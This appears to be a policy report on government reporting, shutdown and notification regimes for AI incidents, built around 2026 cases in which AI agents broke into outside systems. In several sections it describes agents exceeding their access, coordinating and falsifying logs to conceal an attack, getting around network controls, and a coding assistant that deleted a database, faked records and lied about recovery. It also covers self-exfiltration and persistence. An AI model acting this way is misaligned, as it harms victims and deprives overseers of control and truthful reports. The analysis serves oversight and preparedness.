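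The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Two days later its chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). It would have had little reason to consider this if a binding duty already existed. The task force's recommendations are due in the first half of February 2027.

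Companies may comply anyway. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over developers. Emil Michael, the defence official designing the reporting process, has threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against developers that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reported that he also said on 4 November that the task force would soon list all the laws and regulations that already apply to AI developers. The list could be useful because older cybersecurity laws may already require some reports.

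The federal government has a workable definition of a control incident. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The escaped agent would meet this definition once it left the test network, whereas under SB 53 the developer might never have to report it. The practices also cover near misses and recommend that developers preserve evidence and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

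Congress could turn this definition into a duty. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in June 2026, and it would require developers to report incidents. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by 1 December the bill's co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to widen the reporting duty and might proceed without Obernolte. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but the Associated Press expects them to have difficulty legislating, partly because President Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry.

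A more detailed design comes from Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. He modelled it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It has three phases:

1. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no such threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a non-expert to find and exploit software flaws.
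2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. The developer must notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency coordinates an emergency containment if one is needed.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and its documentation, and can require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Under this design, an incident can be reportable before it causes harm. If the developer has claimed that its model cannot break into well-defended networks, a single successful break-in is reportable even if the model took nothing. But a developer could narrow its own reporting duty by making vague or modest claims, so the agency would have to review the cases beforehand. Ortega also limits the regime to publicly released models, so the developer would not have to report the escaped agent, which was still in testing.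 He notes that the same method could cover models that companies use internally.

Any federal reporting duty would need officials who can judge the reports. The government's AI testing centre has no permanent leader and receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Lee and Hedlin put the centre's budget at $15 million.

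### Who can order a shutdown

A government that learns of a runaway system may still lack the power to stop it. The table shows the closest existing powers, none of which is known to have been used against a runaway AI system.

| Jurisdiction | Who could act, and under what law | What they could require | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No agency under a law specific to AI; courts under general law | An injunction against a company, or a warrant to remove harmful software | Depends on the judge |
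| European Union | European Commission, under the AI Act | That a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | No emergency deadline |
| European Union | National authorities, under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive | That a cloud provider take measures to prevent or remedy an incident | The authority sets the time limit |
| China | Regulators, under the 2023 measures on generative AI | That a provider suspend a public service | After a refusal to correct a violation, or directly in serious cases |
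| China | Authorities with the State Council's approval, under the Cybersecurity Law | Temporary limits on network communications in a particular area | No fixed time |

American officials might try to use emergency laws intended for other purposes, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act lets the president block transactions, but only to meet a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, so it fits poorly when an American model escapes from an American company. A better precedent is a 2021 federal court order that allowed the FBI to delete malicious files from hundreds of privately owned computers in the United States. A judge might permit the same for copies of a runaway system on American machines, though finding every copy of a model would be much harder than deleting a small malicious file.

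The other American powers exist only in bills and drafts. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an "emergency order" to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Covering internal use matters because a system can escape before its developer has released it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, which might mean waiting until the harm had begun.

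Anthropic's own draft bill would make a shutdown order hard to obtain. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection. But the escaped agent would continue to break into computers while the department tried to persuade the judge that a large blackout was likely.

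Some lawmakers would rather intervene before release. The American AI Security Act would make developers submit powerful models to the NSA for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review could prevent the release of a dangerous model but would not help officials stop one already running. President Trump's June 2026 executive order provides only for voluntary access and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

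In the European Union, the Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the AI Act it "requests" measures, but it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. This procedure suits a model that has proved too dangerous to sell better than an agent that is moving between servers. Withdrawing a model from the European market also would not stop someone from running a copy in Singapore. NIS2 is more promising in an emergency because a cloud provider can disconnect a machine without the developer's help, but the directive applies only to providers under European jurisdiction.

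The Chinese government has wide authority over its technology companies, so it could probably stop a commercial service quickly whatever the exact legal basis. But the 2023 measures apply only to services for the public, not to a model that a company is still testing. Zhang and colleagues describe a partial test of the government's powers in early 2026, when regulators quickly restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns. The regulators limited who could use the software and did not try to track down copies that had escaped control.

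A state's shutdown order also has no legal force abroad. In the case of the escaped agent, Washington might be able to compel the developer to cancel its access keys and hand over its records, but only Singapore could order the company that rents out the servers to cut them off. Even a state with excellent domestic powers can therefore promise to act only against its own developers and machines.

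### Emergency plans in China and RAND's recommendations

China has gone further than the United States in listing AI among national emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of AI security incidents. The plan is part of an older system under China's Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of any emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

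In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI services in guidelines. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort security incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. Companies should prepare for emergencies, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review their response afterwards. The guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues mention no step in them for warning a foreign government.

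The same paper finds that China's present rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for AI catastrophes are still underdeveloped. It recommends that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of capability. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but such commitments have a poor record. None of the three Chinese companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks has done so, nor have several Western signatories.

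Authority and expertise also belong to different institutions. Lee and Hedlin point out that several Chinese ministries and agencies share supervision of AI, while many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes. These institutes cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal records. In an emergency, officials with the power to order a shutdown might first have to find someone who knows which systems to shut down.

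*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, examines how governments can prepare for a general-purpose AI system that human oversight fails to constrain. It identifies problems at each stage of a response. Governments and developers do not agree on which capabilities or warning signs indicate a loss of control. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests, but a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Companies' safety frameworks contain no clear threshold for an emergency. Containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

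The report's recommendations address the same stages:

- **Detection.** Governments should agree with developers on a definition and on criteria for recognising a loss of control, and should keep track of computing resources.
- **Escalation.** Developers should set procedures for raising the alarm and practise them. Governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose problems.
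- **Containment.** Developers should prepare measures that they can apply quickly and adapt to the incident. Governments should help to secure model weights against theft.

The American practices of October 2026 include a definition that covers loss of control before it causes harm, which is part of what Somani and colleagues wanted. There is less progress on containment. For that stage, RAND recommends that developers prepare the means to stop a system, but it does not propose that governments acquire the legal power to order developers to use them. If a developer hesitated to shut down a profitable service, a government without that power could only try to persuade it.

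### The foreign victim

A state could adopt every measure described so far and still not inform a foreign victim. None of the rules in the reporting table appears to oblige a government to pass a report to a rival state. California may forward reports to its legislature, governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the statute does not list foreign governments. The EU's AI Act comes closer, since it permits the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements. Under China's measures, reports go up the government's own hierarchy.

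National reporting might even leave the victim worse off. If an agent has found a way into Chinese power companies, its developer's report will describe the flaws it used. Under the American practices, companies can share such information with agencies including the NSA, which also spies on foreign networks. Officials there could have good reasons to keep the flaws secret. China's security services would face the same temptation with a report about American networks.

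National powers still help the foreign victim. If a government orders a developer to stop an agent on the developer's own servers, the attacks stop whether or not anyone has told the victim. Once a developer has filed a report, its government can also no longer plead ignorance under the customary duty to prevent harm to other states, although the victim may have trouble proving that the report exists.

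Lawmakers could also close much of the gap with a forwarding clause. If a report showed that a system was acting on computers abroad, the agency receiving the report would have to tell the foreign ministry within an hour, and the ministry would send a short notice to the country concerned. The clause could require the notice to state the system's origin, its location and the steps the developer had taken, while letting the agency withhold technical details that would help an attacker. A separate rule could make the developer contact the affected organisation directly. Clayton has already told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by its models, and the same instruction could cover organisations abroad.

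Through the standing dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose, Beijing would learn which incidents American companies had to report and by when. Otherwise, if Washington said nothing, Chinese officials could not tell whether the American government was hiding an accident or had never required companies to report one.

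## Whether a government would learn of an incident in time

In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing or training them. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The incidents therefore show how quickly others learn of a breach when no law requires a warning, and how much sooner they could learn of it under a duty to notify.

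The wait between a break-in and a warning has three parts. The detection delay lasts until somebody notices what the system did. The investigation delay then lasts until the developer understands the incident well enough to describe it. The notification delay lasts from then until the developer tells the victim or a government.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The best-documented case crossed a border. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregated figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had told the agent to find information about public spending on medicine. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

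| Australian date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team reads the email | 84 |
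| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, the date in California, but it was already 19 June in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the wait as 84 days, counted from 18 June to the email. With both dates in Australian time, the wait was 83 days.

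Nobody knew about the break-in for most of that time. OpenAI found it while reviewing past test and training runs, a review it began after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. Services Australia had not noticed the break-in. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

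OpenAI then waited another 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected, and that it had since learned to inform them even with partial information. It is unclear when in those 29 days OpenAI became sure of its facts, so the investigation delay cannot be separated from the notification delay.

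OpenAI had an opportunity to tell the government in person when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, in early September, about a week before the email. Marles said Altman did not mention the break-in, and it is unclear whether Altman knew of it. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. A direct line between leaders is of little use if staff who know about an incident don't think they need to tell their own leaders.

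The news also moved slowly inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, specialists tested whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on 15 September and rated the impact "low". The prime minister's office heard about it four days later.

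OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the signals directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, did not contact the company until 16 September. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reported that Services Australia first asked for details on 22 September, but the tabled documents, which are better evidence, show that it was in discussions with OpenAI by 19 September.

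A government that receives a warning may want time before anyone else hears of it. Some of the later delay before the public learned of the break-in suited Australian officials. On 18 September a member of the responsible minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents, and asked whether the company would publish this one too. The agency's head of cybersecurity said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

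Because of the delay, the portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident, and another intruder could have used the same flaw in that time. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

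The government's first public account was incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Albanese named three other websites the agent might have contacted, and that Marles said those contacts appeared "entirely normal". But the tabled documents show that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. Early notices will often contain such mistakes, so the sender needs to follow up with corrections.

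### Whether Washington knew, and what Australia has found

There is no public evidence that the U.S. government knew of the Medicare break-in before Australia did, or that it passed on a warning. According to the tabled documents, the Australian government learned of the break-in from OpenAI's email. No U.S. federal statute specifically required OpenAI to report the incident to the U.S. government.

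The federal AI testing centre could have judged such a report, but its director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI safety, according to the Associated Press. Even if an agreement like that of 1971 had bound the United States and Australia, Washington could have complied fully without giving any notice, because it may not have known of anything to report.

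In Australia, a parliamentary committee and a government review have examined the case since October. The committee's hearing established why OpenAI had waited and that Services Australia might never have found the break-in. The review, titled "Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident" in PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, focused on the government's own conduct.

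On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release the review's findings, so the reviewers' view of who caused which delay remains secret. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the published text says only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the text creates no new duty and sets no start date.

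The government plans to put the duty into a bill in 2027, together with a regulator that can impose penalties. National AI standards, due by the end of 2026, are supposed to specify how companies notify the government. In November it was still unclear how many hours or days companies would have. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Hugging Face and the other break-ins

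Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers, discovered an attack on its systems before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates OpenAI's finding to 20 July, when the company moved to contain the agents.

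OpenAI had been running the agents in a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents also tried to conceal what they had done by falsifying logs. False logs can lengthen the detection delay and the investigation delay, because investigators rely on logs to reconstruct what happened.

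The detection delay was short in this case because the victim disclosed the attack three days after it ended. But the developer took four more days to recognise its own part in the attack, which was large and already public. Under Article 2 of the 1971 agreement, that would be an unexplained incident. If the same agents had attacked a Chinese company, officials in Beijing would have had those four days to decide whether a foreign state was behind hundreds of coordinated intruders.

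On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. One of the models had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach was in April, at least three months before the public disclosure, though Anthropic may have told the victims sooner.

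Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. Google confirmed this in September. Anthropic's earliest incident happened a month before Google's, although the site describes Google's as the first known case in which a model left a controlled test and entered real systems. The public therefore can't reliably infer when such incidents happened from the order in which they are disclosed.

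OpenAI gave notice much faster in a later case. Kwon told the October hearing that, the week before, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. It is unclear whether those 48 hours ran from the hack or from OpenAI's discovery of it.

| Incident | When the system acted | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the victim learned | When a government learned | When the public learned |
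|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | Unclear | By 30 July | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Unclear | By September | Unclear | Unclear | By September |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | 11 September, as the victim | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July | Unclear | 16 July; OpenAI's role later that month |
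| OpenAI agent, New South Wales | Around the end of September | Apparently OpenAI | Within about 48 hours | Within about 48 hours | Within about 48 hours, as the victim | By 6 October |

A government is known to appear in only two of these timelines, and in both it was the victim. The U.S. government was also the victim when an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the State Department. In none of these cases is a developer's home government known to have learned of an incident abroad and warned the country concerned, as the duty to notify would require.

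These cases are also a small sample. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. There is no public timeline for most of those incidents or for any that went undetected, so the true delays could be longer than those in the table.

### Which delays a duty could shorten

If OpenAI had been required to notify both governments as soon as it recorded the Medicare incident, Australia could have learned of it on 12 August. That would have removed 29 of the 83 days. The 54 days in which nobody had noticed the incident would have remained, because Article 2 requires states to report incidents but does not require them to look for any.

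The delay in detection was technically avoidable, since OpenAI already held the records of its agents' runs but had not searched them for this kind of behaviour. Its review covered billions of runs and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), goes back to November 2025. In October the company said the data came to around 50 petabytes. It was using about 7,000 specialised chips and spending more than $500,000 a day on the work.

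Monitoring agents while they run should reveal incidents sooner than searching old records. OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for improper internet use. The quick warning to New South Wales is some evidence that this works, although it is only one case and the account is OpenAI's own. A government could shorten the detection delay by requiring such monitoring from every developer that tests agents with access to real networks. This would require a domestic law, which a treaty could commit each side to pass.

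Without a duty to monitor, a duty to notify might discourage developers from looking for incidents. OpenAI found something embarrassing to report by searching its records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Drafters could reduce this problem by starting the notification period when a developer knew or should have known of an incident. The customary duty to prevent harm to other states uses a similar test.

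The investigation delay is the easiest to remove, because a first notice does not need to explain the incident. On 12 August, OpenAI could have written that one of its agents had entered the Medicare portal in June, that nobody had ordered it to do so, and that the company was still checking what the agent had taken. Services Australia could then have taken the portal offline while both sides investigated. The agency also had server logs that OpenAI lacked, and used them to check whether the agent had done more than the email described.

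Such early notices would produce false alarms, because a company searching billions of runs will find many events that look like break-ins but turn out to be harmless. Its government could then flood a rival with warnings. One solution is to send early technical notices directly to the affected organisation and use the channel between governments only for those that meet an agreed threshold.

Deadlines and contact points would shorten the notification delay. By mid-September, OpenAI had a voluntary timetable. According to press reports that an Australian official quoted, it promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Even the longer period, counted from 12 August, would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before the company emailed Services Australia. A known address for urgent notices, staffed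 at all hours, would also have saved the day and a half the email sat in an inbox, and probably several of the days before it reached the prime minister's office.

Slow detection would also have kept the Medicare break-in outside the illustrative article's condition about mistaken attacks. That condition covers only a system that "is acting" on the other side's computers, and the agent had finished weeks before OpenAI noticed.

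The Hugging Face attack suggests that a right to ask would also be useful. The victim knew about the attack before the developer knew that its agents were involved, so a duty on the developer's government to volunteer information would have had no effect until 20 July. The 1976 message codes include a request for the other side to explain a nuclear incident. In an AI version, a government that saw an unexplained attack would describe it to its counterpart, which would have its developers search their records for matching activity. The search might still take days, but the developers would know what to look for, and if the counterpart replied that they were checking, the victim would know that the attack might be an accident.

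### Warning signs before an incident

Governments might gain time if they could recognise a dangerous system before it caused an incident. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a way to do this in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. They adapt a method that American intelligence agencies developed after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. Analysts decide in advance which behaviours would suggest a growing threat (indicators), then look for evidence that those behaviours are occurring (indications).

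The seven indicators for AI are:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, including by coordinating with other AI systems.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs through misstatements or omissions.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or data beyond the authorised limits.
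- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing an unintended goal that gave good results in training but fails in new situations.
- **Drift:** gradually becoming less reliable or less compliant with safety rules after release.

A scale from 0 to 5 turns the indications into a warning level:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
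| 2 | Isolated incidents in systems already in use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents with consistent patterns in systems already in use |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections do not work and there is harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the scale in February 2026 and deliberately did not say which level the world had reached. Later incidents are hard to place on it. The Medicare and Hugging Face agents were in internal tests, which suggests level 1, the second lowest. But the Hugging Face agents entered a real company's systems, coordinated and falsified logs, which could satisfy several conditions for level 4. The scale is largely based on the assumption that a test stays separate from the outside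 world, but both tests affected outsiders. A version for governments would need to classify an incident by what the system reached, even if the developer considered the run research.

The indicators are more useful for shortening the detection delay. Unauthorised resource acquisition can appear as unexpected network connections or unusual permission requests, which is roughly what OpenAI's new alarm is meant to detect. Deception is harder to spot. In a 2025 case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database and created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss. It then falsely claimed the deletion was irreversible, which delayed the recovery. Investigators may therefore lose time if they rely on a system's own account of what it did.

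The method also depends on who can see the evidence. During the Cold War, American analysts could watch for Soviet launches and deployments with their own satellites. Most of the evidence about an AI agent is in its developer's records and its victims' logs, and a foreign government has access to neither unless the victim is one of its own agencies or companies. Warning signs could help a rival state only if developers look for them and someone passes the results to that state.

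Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Future systems may go wrong in ways that are not on the list. By the time the evidence justifies level 4, developers may already have deployed the systems widely. AI systems also act faster than people can respond, so a warning may come too late to act on. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring after release because occasional tests will not be enough for the next generation of models.

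### Whether news of a grave incident would travel faster

Slow reporting of the 2026 incidents is weak evidence that a company or government would be slow to report a grave one, because they were all far less serious than an accidental nuclear launch. Marles called the impact of the Medicare break-in "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records. None is known to have brought two countries near war. Employees who take a month to report a break-in at a statistics website might call a minister within the hour if their agent had shut down a hospital. Moscow told Washington about the fire on K-219 within about a day, although it was not obliged to.

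This argument applies mainly to the notification delay. OpenAI did not report the Medicare break-in in June because it did not know about it. A more serious incident is detected sooner only if its seriousness makes it more visible. A blackout would alert the victim at once, but the victim might not know who had caused it. The Hugging Face attack was large enough for the victim to notice quickly, but OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until 20 July.

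It can also be hard to tell early on how serious an incident is. The Medicare agent created a small test file on a government server and read it back. An intruder preparing sabotage might do the same to check what it could control, and officials inspecting the server would see similar traces. A government that waits for serious harm before sending a warning would miss the period when the other side is most likely to misread the intrusion.

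OpenAI's warning to New South Wales suggests that companies can report faster when they have a strong reason to. By then the Medicare delay had become a public scandal, and Kwon was about to testify in Sydney. A more serious incident would increase the pressure to report, but it would also expose the company to larger penalties and perhaps criminal charges. Australia expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, which would weaken this reason to stay silent.

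## Whether a runaway AI system can be stopped

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the models behind them were still running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them once it recognised them. A system is harder to stop once it reaches other people's machines, harder still once its weights are on computers outside the developer's control, and hardest when copies are running in many countries.

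### On the developer's own servers

A developer has more control over an AI system on its own servers than anyone has had over a nuclear missile after launch. The developer can stop the system by ending the runs, cancelling the agents' access keys and cutting the machines off from the internet. If the software does not respond, staff can turn off the power. A cloud provider can do the same if the developer rents its machines. The home state needs to act only if the developer hesitates, though it may lack the legal power to order a shutdown.

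The developer should be able to confirm easily that a shutdown worked, by checking its list of the runs it started and whether the machines are still sending traffic, unless an agent has tampered with its systems. In that case the list may be wrong. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. An agent with such access might start unscheduled runs or alter the logs, so the developer would have to inspect the machines as well as its records.

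Acting early is harder. OpenAI conceded that some of the first signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Gruetzemacher argues that without much stronger regulation, only developers are likely to stop a system that resists human control before governments have to restrict infrastructure beyond a single data centre. He wants developers to install their own automatic cut-offs.

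### On other people's machines

Axios reported that the Hugging Face agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and gained full administrative control of at least one. The developer can still stop the model at that point, but it cannot remove what the agent has left behind, such as running programs, new accounts or stolen passwords. Likewise, only the owners of the affected systems could be sure of removing the malicious package that an Anthropic model had released.

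The victim may therefore have more of the means to stop a runaway system than the developer does. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been. Third parties may also have to act. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions others whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used in the attack. Each of them would have had to replace those credentials before the incident could be considered contained.

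Only the victims' logs can show whether the clean-up has worked. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions and found that no unauthorised change had reached the software it released. A victim with poorer logs would know less about what the agents had done. Dubach (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's finding does not prove that the agents were unable to change the software or that they accessed nothing else.

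The developer's home state has no authority over a foreign victim's servers, but it can require the developer to hand over a list of every machine the agent entered, every account it used and every file it changed. The duty to render the agent harmless then consists largely of sharing much more technical detail than a first warning would require.

### Weights outside the developer's control

In the invented case of the escaped agent, the model has copied its weights to rented servers in Singapore and can run without the developer's computers. Somebody has to find the servers, disconnect them, preserve their contents as evidence and determine whether the copy has sent its weights anywhere else. The hosting company could disconnect the servers within minutes of learning which customer to look for, either on its own initiative or on Singapore's orders. The developer can supply records of the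 original transfer and a description of the files.

A copy on a hacked machine is harder to remove than one on a rented server, because there is no customer account to close and the owner may not know it is there. But the weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so moving them should leave a trace in network records, and running the model at a useful speed requires specialised chips that most computers lack. These limits make an active copy easier to find than ordinary malicious software.

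Speed matters most just after the escape. Gruetzemacher calls this period the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has begun to operate independently but still depends on machines that people can identify. If the United States took three days to tell Singapore about the escaped agent, the window might have closed by then.

The hosting company can confirm that it has wiped its servers, but nobody can confirm that no other copy exists. A copy on a disconnected disk does nothing until someone runs it. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices and leaves behind a program that restarts it when governments relax their controls. He expects such a system to run very slowly. There is no sign that any existing system has done this, but someone who stole the weights could keep a spare copy far more easily.

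### Openly published weights

Once developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, they cannot recall them. They also cannot repair a weakness discovered later in the downloaded copies, because they do not host those copies. People can cheaply remove such a model's safeguards, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

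A particular system built on published weights can still be stopped. If the freight broker's agent had used such a model, the broker could have shut it down just as quickly. But an agent that escaped and lost its weights could be restored from a download, so accounting for every copy would achieve nothing. Containment would have to consist of stopping the runs that had gone wrong and repairing the flaws they exploited.

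The developer of a published model also has no records of what other people do with it. A state whose leading companies publish their weights could therefore promise a rival much less than a state whose companies keep them private, even if both governments acted in good faith.

### Whether current systems could copy themselves and persist

An AI system can get outside its developer's control if someone steals or publishes its weights. It is less certain that a system could get out by itself. AISI measures the skills this would require with RepliBench, a set of tasks that cover obtaining model weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

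AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and in a real attempt a system would have to complete many steps in sequence unnoticed. The models did best at early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also quotes AISI as saying there is "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

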